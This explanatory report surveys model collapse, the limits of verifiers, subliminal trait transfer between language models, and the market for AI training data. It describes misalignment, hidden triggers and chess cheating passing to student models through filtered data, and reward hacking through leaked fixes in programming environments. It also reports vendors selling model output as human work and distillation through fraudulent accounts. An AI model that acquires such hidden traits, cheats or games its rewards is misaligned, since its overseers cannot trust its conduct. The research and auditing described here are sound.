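*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* works out how, again for linear regression. A model learns d features from n human examples, answers m new questions with some deliberate random noise of size s, and then trains on its own answers. Without a verifier, the resulting error is of the order of

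d/n + ds²/m

The first term is the error the model already had, and the second comes from the noise. Training on unchecked answers therefore does not improve the model, no matter how many there are.

Suppose a verifier accepts only answers within a distance δ of the truth. If the noise is large enough and enough answers pass, the first term is multiplied by about (δ/s)⁴. Setting δ to half the noise level s would cut the old error to about a sixteenth of its size.

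The noise helps because it gives the verifier a range of answers to select from. Suppose the model's best guess is that a kettle holds 1.5 litres, when it holds 1.7. If the model always answers 1.5, a strict verifier rejects every answer and the error remains. If its answers vary, some will be close to 1.7, and training on those corrects the error.

With too little noise, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model could already handle, so the accepted data are accurate but cover fewer of the subjects the model needs help with. Stricter checking can also backfire when developers update only part of a model, as they often do to save computing power. Fewer answers pass, and errors in the fixed part begin to distort the rest. When developers update the whole model over several rounds, sufficiently strict checking shrinks the original error by a constant factor each round.

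That analysis assumes a verifier that never misjudges an answer. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, allow for verifiers with mistaken beliefs. In their model, early rounds of training can bring real gains, but over time the student moves towards the verifier's beliefs. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the student gets there but not where it ends up. If the verifier is biased, the gains level off and may reverse.

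Yi and colleagues also trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own output, filtered by a verifier, the model produced digits that looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. Without the verifier, the same procedure ruined the model. The verifier in effect supplied some of the information from the missing images.

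The quality of the verifier limits what repeated training can achieve. Running a program's tests provides new evidence each time, but an AI judge's verdicts reflect its preferences as well as its knowledge. Yi and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work in which selecting outputs by an outside reward pushed a model towards the highest-scoring ones until little variety remained. A verifier can therefore prevent the collapse caused by accumulating errors but still cause another kind, the loss of variety.

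### Models that train on one another

Most of this research follows one model and its descendants, but a web page may come from any company's chatbot, and a model may learn from several others. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such arrangements as a network. Each point is a model or a source of human data, and an arrow runs from each teacher to the model that learns from it. In each round, every model that has a teacher trains on fresh output from its teachers.

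Wu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a model in a network of models that learn from one another avoids collapse if everything it learns from can be traced back to a stable source. It collapses if it learns, even indirectly, from a model that has no connection to one. A stable source, such as a supply of human data or a model that nobody updates, does not itself learn from anything in the network.

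| Arrangement | Result over many rounds |
|---|---|
| A model learns only from its own output | Collapse |
| Two models learn only from each other | Collapse |
| A model learns from its own output and from human data | Error stays under control |
| A student learns only from a teacher that has a stable source | Error stays under control |
| A student learns from human data and from a model in a closed loop | Collapse |

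The fourth arrangement shows why distillation can work even when every example is synthetic, since the teacher has human data that the student lacks. A developer could most easily miss the fifth. A firm might keep excellent human data and still import errors from a supplier whose model has been learning only from itself. To rule this out, the firm would need to know where the supplier's training data came from, as well as its own.

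The result is a limited guide to real companies because it describes what happens over many rounds and assumes that all the models are trying to learn the same thing. A stable source can also be a poor one, because a model that nobody updates will pass on the same mistakes every round, although they will not compound. Wu and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models that all learned from one another became more accurate but more alike, so a network can avoid collapse and still lose some variety.

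### Why leading models kept improving

Leading models kept improving as AI text spread across the web. The research suggests several reasons, the simplest being that developers added new data to the old instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. Human text from before ChatGPT remains available, and recent web pages still include a lot of human writing.

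Developers also filter the data they add, which Yi and colleagues describe as common practice. Many student models learn from a stronger teacher model, which can improve them in a single step without creating a loop. Finally, only a few generations of models have appeared since AI text became common, whereas the most alarming theorems are about what happens after very many.

None of these studies measures how much each factor contributed to a leading commercial model. From the evidence, I would rank retained human data and verification first, since each changes the result in theory and in small experiments.

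However, better average scores do not rule out early collapse. Ott points out that rare patterns can begin to disappear while average performance looks stable. A model could get better at mathematics and coding while losing the names of small villages, and most tests would show only the improvement. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists more specific warning signs, including fewer distinct word sequences, higher probabilities for already common words, and worse answers about rare subjects.

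Xie and Hu also describe collapse as generally irreversible. That is true when the developers of a chain of models have lost the original data, because retraining cannot restore a fact that is no longer recorded anywhere. A developer who kept the data can train a new model on it.

Not every chain of learners gets worse as each learns from the last. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a model in which successive generations settle on a stable, well-structured dataset. The networks are simplified, so the result may not carry over to language models. The stable dataset could also be more regular than the original, which would be good for grammar but bad for a record of unusual local facts.

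### Which human data matter, and who would lose first

The theory suggests that human data are most valuable where examples are scarce and where no computer can check the answer. A large collection of kettle reviews would gain little from another thousand ordinary ones but a lot from one person's report of a jammed lid, because a model cannot work it out from other reviews and a verifier has nothing to compare it with. Reports of recent events are valuable for the same reason. Human ratings on matters of taste are also valuable, because otherwise an AI judge would set the standard alone. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interactions with AI systems to become more valuable too.

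They also warn that rare cases often concern marginalised groups, so losing them would make models less fair. The inference is reasonable, but their experiments did not test it. The closest evidence in these studies is the loss of glasses and accessories from generated faces.

Under this mechanism, chance would tend to first remove whatever appears in the fewest documents, regardless of its importance. A dialect with 100,000 pages online would be fairly safe, even if those pages were a tiny fraction of the web. The opening hours of a village clinic, an uncommon side effect of a drug or a family's account of a local flood might each appear on only one or two pages, so they would disappear first.

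Dialects face a different risk, because developers' choices can remove them much faster than chance would. A model set to favour likely words will tend to write in the standard form of a language. Rephrasing web pages into an instructive tone can have the same effect, and a quality filter may misclassify dialect as bad writing. Trying to remove AI text could also do harm. Open Pangram misclassified older bilingual pages as AI writing so often that a developer who deleted everything it flagged would lose much of what bilingual communities had written.

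Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, show why losses at this stage are hard to repair. They study statistical methods that select the most relevant variables before a model is fitted, and test them on a dataset with 4,088 gene measurements for only 71 samples. When models supplied the labels over repeated rounds, the methods began to select different variables, and predictions got worse even when the final model used real labels. Keeping earlier data can prevent this, but only if the relevant variables still rank above the irrelevant ones when the labels are combined. By analogy, if a filter has removed most of the pages in a dialect, better training on the remaining pages will not recover what was lost.

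When an AI judge selects training data, minority views are most at risk. If the judge scores a common opinion slightly higher than an equally well-argued unusual one, each round of selection will shift the data a little further towards the common opinion. A larger training set would not correct this, because the judge would apply the same preference to every new example. Developers could check for this by setting aside human texts that express unusual views and testing, after each round, whether the judge still accepts them and whether the model can still produce similar ones.

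## Can one AI pass its traits to another through ordinary-looking data?

Yes, this has happened in experiments, most strongly when both AIs derive from the same original model. If a language model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second copy of that model is trained on the lists, the copy will start naming the owl as its favourite animal. Researchers call it subliminal learning when a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that has no apparent connection with the trait. It can get past the filters and AI judges that developers place between teacher and student, because those check the content of each example, and each example looks harmless.

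### The experiment with owls and numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. They instructed a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, using a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. This model, the teacher, then continued lists of numbers. The team deleted every reply that broke a strict numbers-only format and used the rest to fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the original model that never saw the owl instruction. They then asked the student about its favourite animal.

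Student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the paper. Students whose teacher had no favourite named that same animal or tree 12% of the time. This comparison matters because fine-tuning on any list of numbers could change how a model answers unrelated questions. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

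Misalignment, here a tendency to give harmful answers, passed to students in the same way. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's lists of numbers gave harmful answers even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the team kept only examples that reached correct answers and looked harmless. Students of the misaligned teacher still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

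The filters could have missed some subtle clue. To check, Cloud and colleagues asked other models to classify the data, showed examples to a model without training it on them, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Numbers from a small version of GPT-4.1 changed students built on that version but not students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained an ordinary clue about owls, Qwen2.5 should have been able to pick it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same earlier model.

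An independent team confirmed the main result in models that anyone can download, but the effect varied by model and by trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found large effects in Qwen2.5, smaller ones in Gemma 3 and almost none in Ministral. In Qwen2.5, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Lists of chess moves also passed on traits, though less well than numbers.

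### Why copying one output can change another

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains part of this. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If teacher and student start with the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, normally moves the student closer to the teacher and cannot move it further away.

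A simplified version, based on the derivation by Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, fits in one line:

s · t ≈ η × |Jt|² ≥ 0

Here t is the list of changes that gave the teacher its trait, with one entry per weight, and s is the list of changes in the student's first training step. s · t is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. J measures how strongly each weight affects the outputs the student copies, so Jt is the gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's. The step size η is positive and a square is never negative, so s · t can't be negative.

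Suppose a model has only two weights, and the teacher's training raised them by 0.2 and 0.1. The student copies an output equal to the first weight minus the second, so the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's. With a step size of 0.5, the student raises its first weight by 0.05 and lowers its second by 0.05. The second weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes is still positive, s · t = 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the student is now closer to the teacher overall.

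If the two models had started from different weights, the gap in their outputs would also reflect all their other differences, and closing it could move the student in any direction. The theorem no longer guarantees the direction in that case, though it doesn't rule out transfer.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated a demonstration by Cloud and colleagues with a small image-recognition network that has 13 outputs. Ten stand for the digits 0 to 9, and three have no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using only the first ten. The student started with the weights the teacher had before training and learned to copy only the three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. Although it never trained on a handwritten digit or a label, the student recognised 55% of digits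 on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

The theorem covers only a single step, but real training takes many, so Kitkana and Arora compared each of the student's updates with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The average similarity was 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, and the small effects added up. When the researchers removed the helpful part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the student copied the three outputs just as well as before.

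### The dispute over the cause

The theorem does not settle what happens in language models, because it is about teachers whose weights have changed. The owl teacher had the same weights as its student and differed only in its instruction.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to a common fine-tuning method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank limits how complicated a change these added weights can make. In Qwen2.5, a liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened at higher ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights.

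Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student trained by a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when tested without one. The original model mentioned them in 9%. On this evidence, they call subliminal learning fragile.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how the trait passes from teacher to student. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that pushes a model towards some behaviour when added to its internal activity. They found that instructing the teacher to love cats acts much like adding such a vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the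 preference passed to the student. Undoing the matching change in the trained student removed more than half of the preference it had acquired.

This account also predicts which traits will transfer. In Qwen2.5, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's stated favourite, and students did not acquire those preferences either. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) further supports the account. It describes an experiment that used a steering vector to bias the teacher and then recovered a very similar vector from the teacher's number lists.

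These two explanations are mostly compatible, since one describes when transfer happens and the other how. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, and reported that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser, a training procedure that scales the update to each weight separately.

The real conflict is with Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026). In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, they got transfer with full fine-tuning and a plain, non-adaptive optimiser. Their model, Pythia-160M, is far smaller than those in the other two studies. They also passed preferences between models that differed in their original random weights, pretraining data, size or design. For each pairing, they trained thousands of students with varied settings and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

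| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same original random weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different original weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

In the last group, 774 students were above every control, whereas chance would rarely put more than 229 there. So the effect requires neither LoRA nor a shared starting point, and Cloud and colleagues overstated their finding when they claimed that it occurs only within one base model. But the typical gain between unrelated models is too small to detect in an experiment with a few runs.

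The simplest reading of the evidence is that LoRA and shared weights make transfer much easier but are not essential to it. Even if the effect were a LoRA artefact, it could still do harm in practice, because many fine-tuning services use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues saw some of their strongest results on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

### Which traits can pass

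A favourite animal is a simple trait that a few words in a system prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits could pass between copies of a Qwen model.

- **A skill.** A teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated requests. Its student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, against 95% for the teacher.
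- **A hidden trigger.** A teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.
- **Cheating.** A teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of control teachers.

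The student always fell short of the teacher. Besides a list of numbers, the chess students trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which show how close it came to writing something else. Another skill, predicting the outputs of a random mathematical function, transferred only when students had such probabilities as well as the text. A developer who buys a finished text dataset would not normally receive these probabilities.

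The steering explanation also fits the skills less well. The best steering vector the team could find raised letter-counting accuracy to only 49%. It produced no correct answers for counts outside the training range, where the student got 11% right. A single vector may therefore explain a preference but only part of a skill.

A student can also pick up a trait that differs from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's data changed a student's preference for each of 30 related options, such as colours. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, another option gained more than the one the teacher favoured. A developer who tested only for the trait they were worried about could therefore miss a related one.

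In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that the effect can spread from text to pictures. They trained students on numbers alone, using a Qwen model that handles both text and images. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of unrelated images shifted towards the teacher's favourite subject. They then used some of these students to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a student whose teacher favoured cats, the generator drew cats more often, and the increase was 9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Favourite colours and art styles barely appeared in the pictures.

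The same study shows that a student model can pick up its teacher's topic without the teacher's attitude towards it. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, nearly as often as students of a teacher that loved cats (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). Students of a teacher that hated owls, however, rarely named the owl as their favourite.

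### When the teacher is only a judge

As AI judges replace human raters, many student models learn from a judge's scores as well as from another model's text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write lists of numbers and a biased judge choose the better list from each pair. After training on these choices, the student moved towards the judge's trait, although the judge had written none of the data. Each choice carries only one bit of information, but the effect grew over repeated rounds.

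In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a setup closer to current post-training practice, in which a student repeatedly writes several attempts and learns from one judge's scores. The attempts consisted of numbers or invented syllables. They ran each experiment twice from the same starting point, with judges that preferred different animals, to separate the effect of the judge's preference from the other effects of training.

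The researchers found a small but reliable effect in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, text type and animals. A typical shift changed the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in most of these 17 combinations the student's actual answers hardly changed. The researchers detected no transfer from judges built on a different model family. A developer could therefore lower this risk by choosing a judge unrelated to the student, although such a judge would still pass on its open preferences through its scores.

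### What inspectors can find

People who check training data by reading it may not be able to tell what a model will learn from it. Van der Weijden and colleagues studied number lists that passed on a teacher model's liking for pandas. They trained a simple classifier to tell these lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal lies in small statistical tendencies spread over thousands of examples. Tang and colleagues showed this for Pythia by replacing the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. These lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the original effect, but in OLMo models the same replacement kept only 5% to 36%.

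Harmless-looking data can also cause harm in ways other than subliminal learning. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Analysis tools can sometimes find traits that readers miss. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes SALVE, a method that looks for the instruction that best explains a dataset. SALVE first finds a prompt, made of numbers instead of words, that helps a model predict the data. It then has the model put that prompt into ordinary language and keeps the wordings that predict the data best. In 18 of 20 runs, the result named the teacher's favourite animal, which most other methods never did. This seems to weaken the original suggestion that filtering might fail even in principle. In these tests, however, SALVE ran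 on the same model that had written the data, so an inspector would probably need to know which model that was.

Finding the trait is easier than finding the examples that transmit it. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) ranked training examples by their estimated influence on the student's preference and removed the most influential. In one Qwen model, this removed a liking for dogs but worked less well for elephants. Results also varied between models, and the team found no consistent reason. A more reliable method masks only the tokens where teachers with different favourites would have diverged, but it requires several comparison teachers, which a buyer of data won't have.

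Developers can also change how the student trains. Liminal training keeps the student close to the original model at first, then gradually loosens the restriction. It reduced transfer from both numbers and reasoning traces in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). But in the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that it mainly delayed the effect, and the student still reached 49% accuracy, compared with 55% without it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new kinds of task and a method that can prevent it without harming the student's intended work. Amjith and colleagues inspected trained students instead of their data, and could identify nearly every student's trait from the changes in its weights.

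None of these methods is yet reliable enough to replace knowing where the data came from. Suppose the kettle firm's writer had been told to favour one brand, and the firm deleted every review that mentioned it. If the shopping model came from the same base model as the writer, it might still favour that brand, and its buying agent might do the same in every purchase. No one has tested this case, but it closely resembles the experiments.

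To judge that risk, the firm would need a record of which model wrote the reviews, which base model it came from, what instructions it had and how its developers had fine-tuned it. A label marking the reviews as synthetic would not help. Someone who distils a company's model without permission is unlikely to have this information, but the firm has it for its own writing model and can keep it whether or not a law requires it to. The firm can then choose a writing model from a different family, or test the shopping model before release on the brands and topics in the writing model's instructions.

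## Who makes, sells and owns the data that AI systems train on?

The kettle firm can record where its data came from because it made most of the data itself. Large AI developers also buy data, often from companies that hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and students to produce it. Mercor, a US vendor, had revenue of about $614 million in the first half of 2026. Some vendors sell model-generated data as human work. Ownership is also in dispute. American developers accuse Chinese rivals of training on their models' answers without permission, and authors have accused one of those American developers, Anthropic, of training on pirated copies of their books.

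### What vendors sell

Much of this data is for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, explain that a market for it grew because there was no stock of tasks comparable to the web, which every developer could use for pretraining. People have had to build most of the tasks from scratch.

The basic product is a task written by a specialist, with a correct solution and a way to score attempts. The specialists work part-time or full-time, on contracts that typically last at least three months. For GDPval, a test of more than 1,000 work tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI used experts with an average of 14 years' experience. One task is to file a tax return for an invented person.

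Vendors also build simulated workplaces, called environments. An agent can practise on a copy of a food delivery site without placing real orders. More than 35 companies sell environments, and OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites. A developer pays for a copy once and can reuse it for later models. The developer can also train models on the logs of earlier runs, so each environment keeps producing synthetic data.

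Other tasks come from records of real work. SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, started with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to openly licensed software. An automated process kept a change only if it passed several checks, including that at least one test failed before the change and that every failing test passed after it. About 5% of the changes passed, which produced 21,336 tasks. In each task, a model gets the software as it was before the change and has to make the tests pass. The original programmers supplied the problem, a solution and the verifier, although they were only trying to fix their software.

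Private code is in such demand that Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just to get it.

Prices for training data vary widely. Two 2026 articles on Huxiu (虎嗅网), a Chinese business news site, give figures for China. *AI 数据公司凶猛* gives prices for records of people's behaviour, and *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* gives prices for ordinary questions and answers.

| Product | Reported price | Source |
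|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website for agents to practise on | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Record of a work task with every step | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | 虎嗅网 |
| Record of a user's behaviour | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) | 虎嗅网 |
| Legal, medical or programming question with its answer | 50 yuan ($7) | 虎嗅网 |

### How one rubric grades thousands of answers

A kettle repairer might write a task for the shopping model in which a customer says the kitchen loses power whenever the kettle boils, and asks what to do. The repairer would also write a rubric with four criteria.

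| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the customer to stop using the kettle | 5 |
| Suggests trying another appliance in the same socket | 3 |
| Mentions the warranty | 2 |
| Suggests opening the kettle while it is plugged in | −10 |

An AI judge reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is

r = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ + w₄y₄) / 10

Here w is the number of points for a criterion, y is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and 10 is the highest possible total. An answer that tells the customer to stop using the kettle and mentions the warranty scores 0.7. An answer that gives all the good advice but also the dangerous advice scores 0.

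In one common method, the model writes several answers to each task and the judge scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the average for that task more likely, and the others less likely. With 500 tasks, eight answers to each and 20 rounds of training, the judge scores 80,000 answers.

Any gap in the rubric affects all 80,000 grades. None of the four criteria mentions leaks, so an answer that ignores a puddle around the kettle loses no points. The judge also has to interpret the rubric, for instance by deciding whether "be careful with it" counts as telling the customer to stop.

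People still write most rubrics, according to Kourabi and Patel, and Mercor produces many of them. A few companies are trying to get models to write them too. If they succeed, experts might only have to check the criteria, or developers might leave the experts out altogether.

### How much money is involved

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment service. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by the US news site The Information, which obtained a financial document from the company. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $559 million, came from model developers. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be around $410 million for those six months.

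In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says that the company's network includes more than five million experts. If they had shared that $410 million equally, each would have received about $82, so most probably earned little or nothing. Foody also says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, so the company now depends heavily on AI to organise the human expertise it sells.

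Mercor says it has reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). That figure is June's revenue multiplied by twelve, and Mercor has not yet earned that much in a year. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

Kourabi and Patel put the revenue of Surge AI, a competitor, at nearly $1 billion a year, while Forbes puts it at about $1.2 billion in 2024, a figure that 虎嗅网 repeats. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, but several developers mostly stopped using it after Meta invested, to keep Meta from learning which data they wanted. Snorkel AI, which started with software for labelling data automatically, now also sells datasets made by experts.

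The Chinese market is much smaller. 虎嗅网 puts annual budgets for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan ($300 million). Yet investors were reportedly discussing valuing UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, at $2.5 billion, which only makes sense if budgets grow quickly.

### Why spending on people rose while synthetic data spread

So far, synthetic data has mostly changed data workers' jobs rather than eliminated them. A model can write a thousand more kettle reviews for almost nothing, but developers need a reliable way to tell good reviews from bad ones. They therefore pay people for fewer ordinary answers and more tasks, rubrics and environments.

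This work is worth more when it is reused. If the repairer charged $200 for each task and its rubric, all 500 would cost $100,000, or $1.25 for each of the 80,000 graded answers, plus the cost of running the judge. A developer could reuse them for the next model without paying the repairer again, whereas a developer that used people to grade every answer would have to pay them again for each model.

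China's experience suggests another reason. 虎嗅网 describes how Chinese developers spent about two years training their models on the outputs of stronger ones, reaching 80–90% of the leading models' performance at low cost. They then found that they could not surpass those models by imitating them. Because developers had relied on imitation, few companies had built networks of experts or simulated workplaces, and developers with money to spend could not find enough good suppliers.

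Some spending has less to do with the value of human knowledge. A buyer for a leading Chinese developer told 虎嗅网 that companies had approved large data budgets at the start of the year and saw no harm in using them up, especially as advanced chips were hard to get. The buyer also said that outside vendors take on work that is risky under copyright or privacy law, which shields the developer.

I think the first explanation, that people now supply the tasks and standards, fits the evidence best, because it matches what developers are buying. But no study separates these causes, and some of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Higher spending also doesn't mean that people produce a larger share of training data, since their share could be shrinking while each hour of their work costs more.

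The growth may not continue. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, which would let it avoid paying vendors' profit margins. Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as other businesses start to buy its services. It also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% to 56%. If contractors' pay is the main direct cost, as current figures suggest, contractors would get at most 44% of revenue instead of two thirds.

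### Pay, security and consent

Contractors at the bottom of a long supply chain get a much smaller share of the money. 虎嗅网 traces an order from a Beijing developer for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. Each company in the chain kept part of the payment and passed on the work.

| Who takes the work | Price per item | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Main contractor | 50 yuan | 100% |
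| Regional subcontractor | 30 yuan | 60% |
| Campus agents and organisers of part-time work | 12 to 15 yuan | 24% to 30% |
| College students who write the items | 1.5 to 3 yuan | 3% to 6% |

A student who spent ten minutes on each item would earn 9 to 18 yuan ($1.30 to $2.70) an hour. At that rate, a student has good reason to let a chatbot write a medical answer rather than check it carefully.

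Data workers also have to trust vendors with personal information that they cannot take back once it leaks. Attackers breached Mercor's systems in March 2026, and the leak of about four terabytes of data led to a class action. Meta paused its work with the company, and Dina (2026) writes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor lost that work because of the breach.

Consent is harder to establish for records of ordinary work. 虎嗅网 describes the founder of a profitable AI app who asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice. The friend suggested selling the app's user data instead, and the price tempted the founder. The users may have accepted terms that allow such a sale, but few probably expected to supply training data when they opened the app.

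Sales of failed companies raise a similar problem. An employer usually owns the code its staff write, so a buyer may not need the programmers' permission. Business records can also contain messages from customers and suppliers, who would be affected by the sale but might never find out about it.

### Model output sold as human work

Some vendors sell reasoning traces, which are step-by-step records of how a model works through a problem. According to 虎嗅网, they collect the traces from leading models, tidy the format, check a few by hand and sell them as advanced reasoning data. Some vendors made tens of millions of yuan this way within a few months. People in the industry expect the trade to fade because developers can generate such data themselves.

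The deception is clearer when a buyer has paid for human work. In the chain of subcontractors, buyers usually check between 3% and 5% of the items. Contractors therefore do the first 5% carefully and use scripts to fill in the rest. A random check should expose this, because about 19 in 20 items would be scripted. The trick works only if buyers check the first items or cannot recognise the scripted ones.

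虎嗅网 also reports accounts of vendors putting experts' names on synthetic data. Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher, writes that a few leading vendors employ experts, while many small ones sell almost only synthetic data that people have barely looked at. These accounts come mostly from industry insiders, some of them anonymous. They describe how the practices work but do not measure how common they are.

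A buyer that cannot tell human data from model-generated data may pay an expert's price for something it could generate cheaply. It may also rely on the data as its stable source of human data and use it to correct a model's errors, when that same model wrote the data. If that model is related to the buyer's own, the data could also pass on hidden traits.

Buyers now test a vendor's data by training one copy of a model with it and another without it, then comparing the two. They blacklist vendors whose data does not improve the model. The test has limits, because the same batch sometimes improves one developer's model but not another's.

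Verifiers can be faulty too. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two thirds of the programming environments in a set released by Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, leaked information through the software's record of past changes. A model could find the fix in that record instead of working it out, and training would reward it for looking. They say that Chinese developers assign few people to this problem because senior researchers mostly work on making models more capable.

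Some vendors also have a conflict of interest. 虎嗅网 describes companies that publish a test on which leading models do badly, then sell data that will raise the scores. A vendor can make models fail by writing unclear questions or by rejecting correct answers that use an unexpected method. Faulty grading can easily go unnoticed, even in a test that isn't part of such a scheme. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

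### Who owns a model's answers?

Developers routinely distil their own models. The practice becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of breaching its terms by training on Claude's answers. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

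| Company | Exchanges | What they were after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of tools by agents |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading with rubrics and replies that avoid censored topics |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies but accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. In some of them, it had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which would let DeepSeek train a model on Claude's judgements as well as Claude's text. A score is short, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much each company gained.

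虎嗅网 says between 10,000 and 100,000 excellent examples can noticeably improve a model in a particular field within weeks. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are at least 130 times as many, though not every exchange makes a good example. Anthropic says it traced each campaign to its developer with high confidence, partly from technical details of the requests. It could count the exchanges but had less evidence of how much they improved the finished models.

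In July 2026 China's commerce ministry answered the wider accusation by saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports. NVIDIA's open use of Alibaba's Qwen3 models is one example, but it differs from what Anthropic complained about, which was breaking a service's terms, because anyone may download the Qwen3 models.

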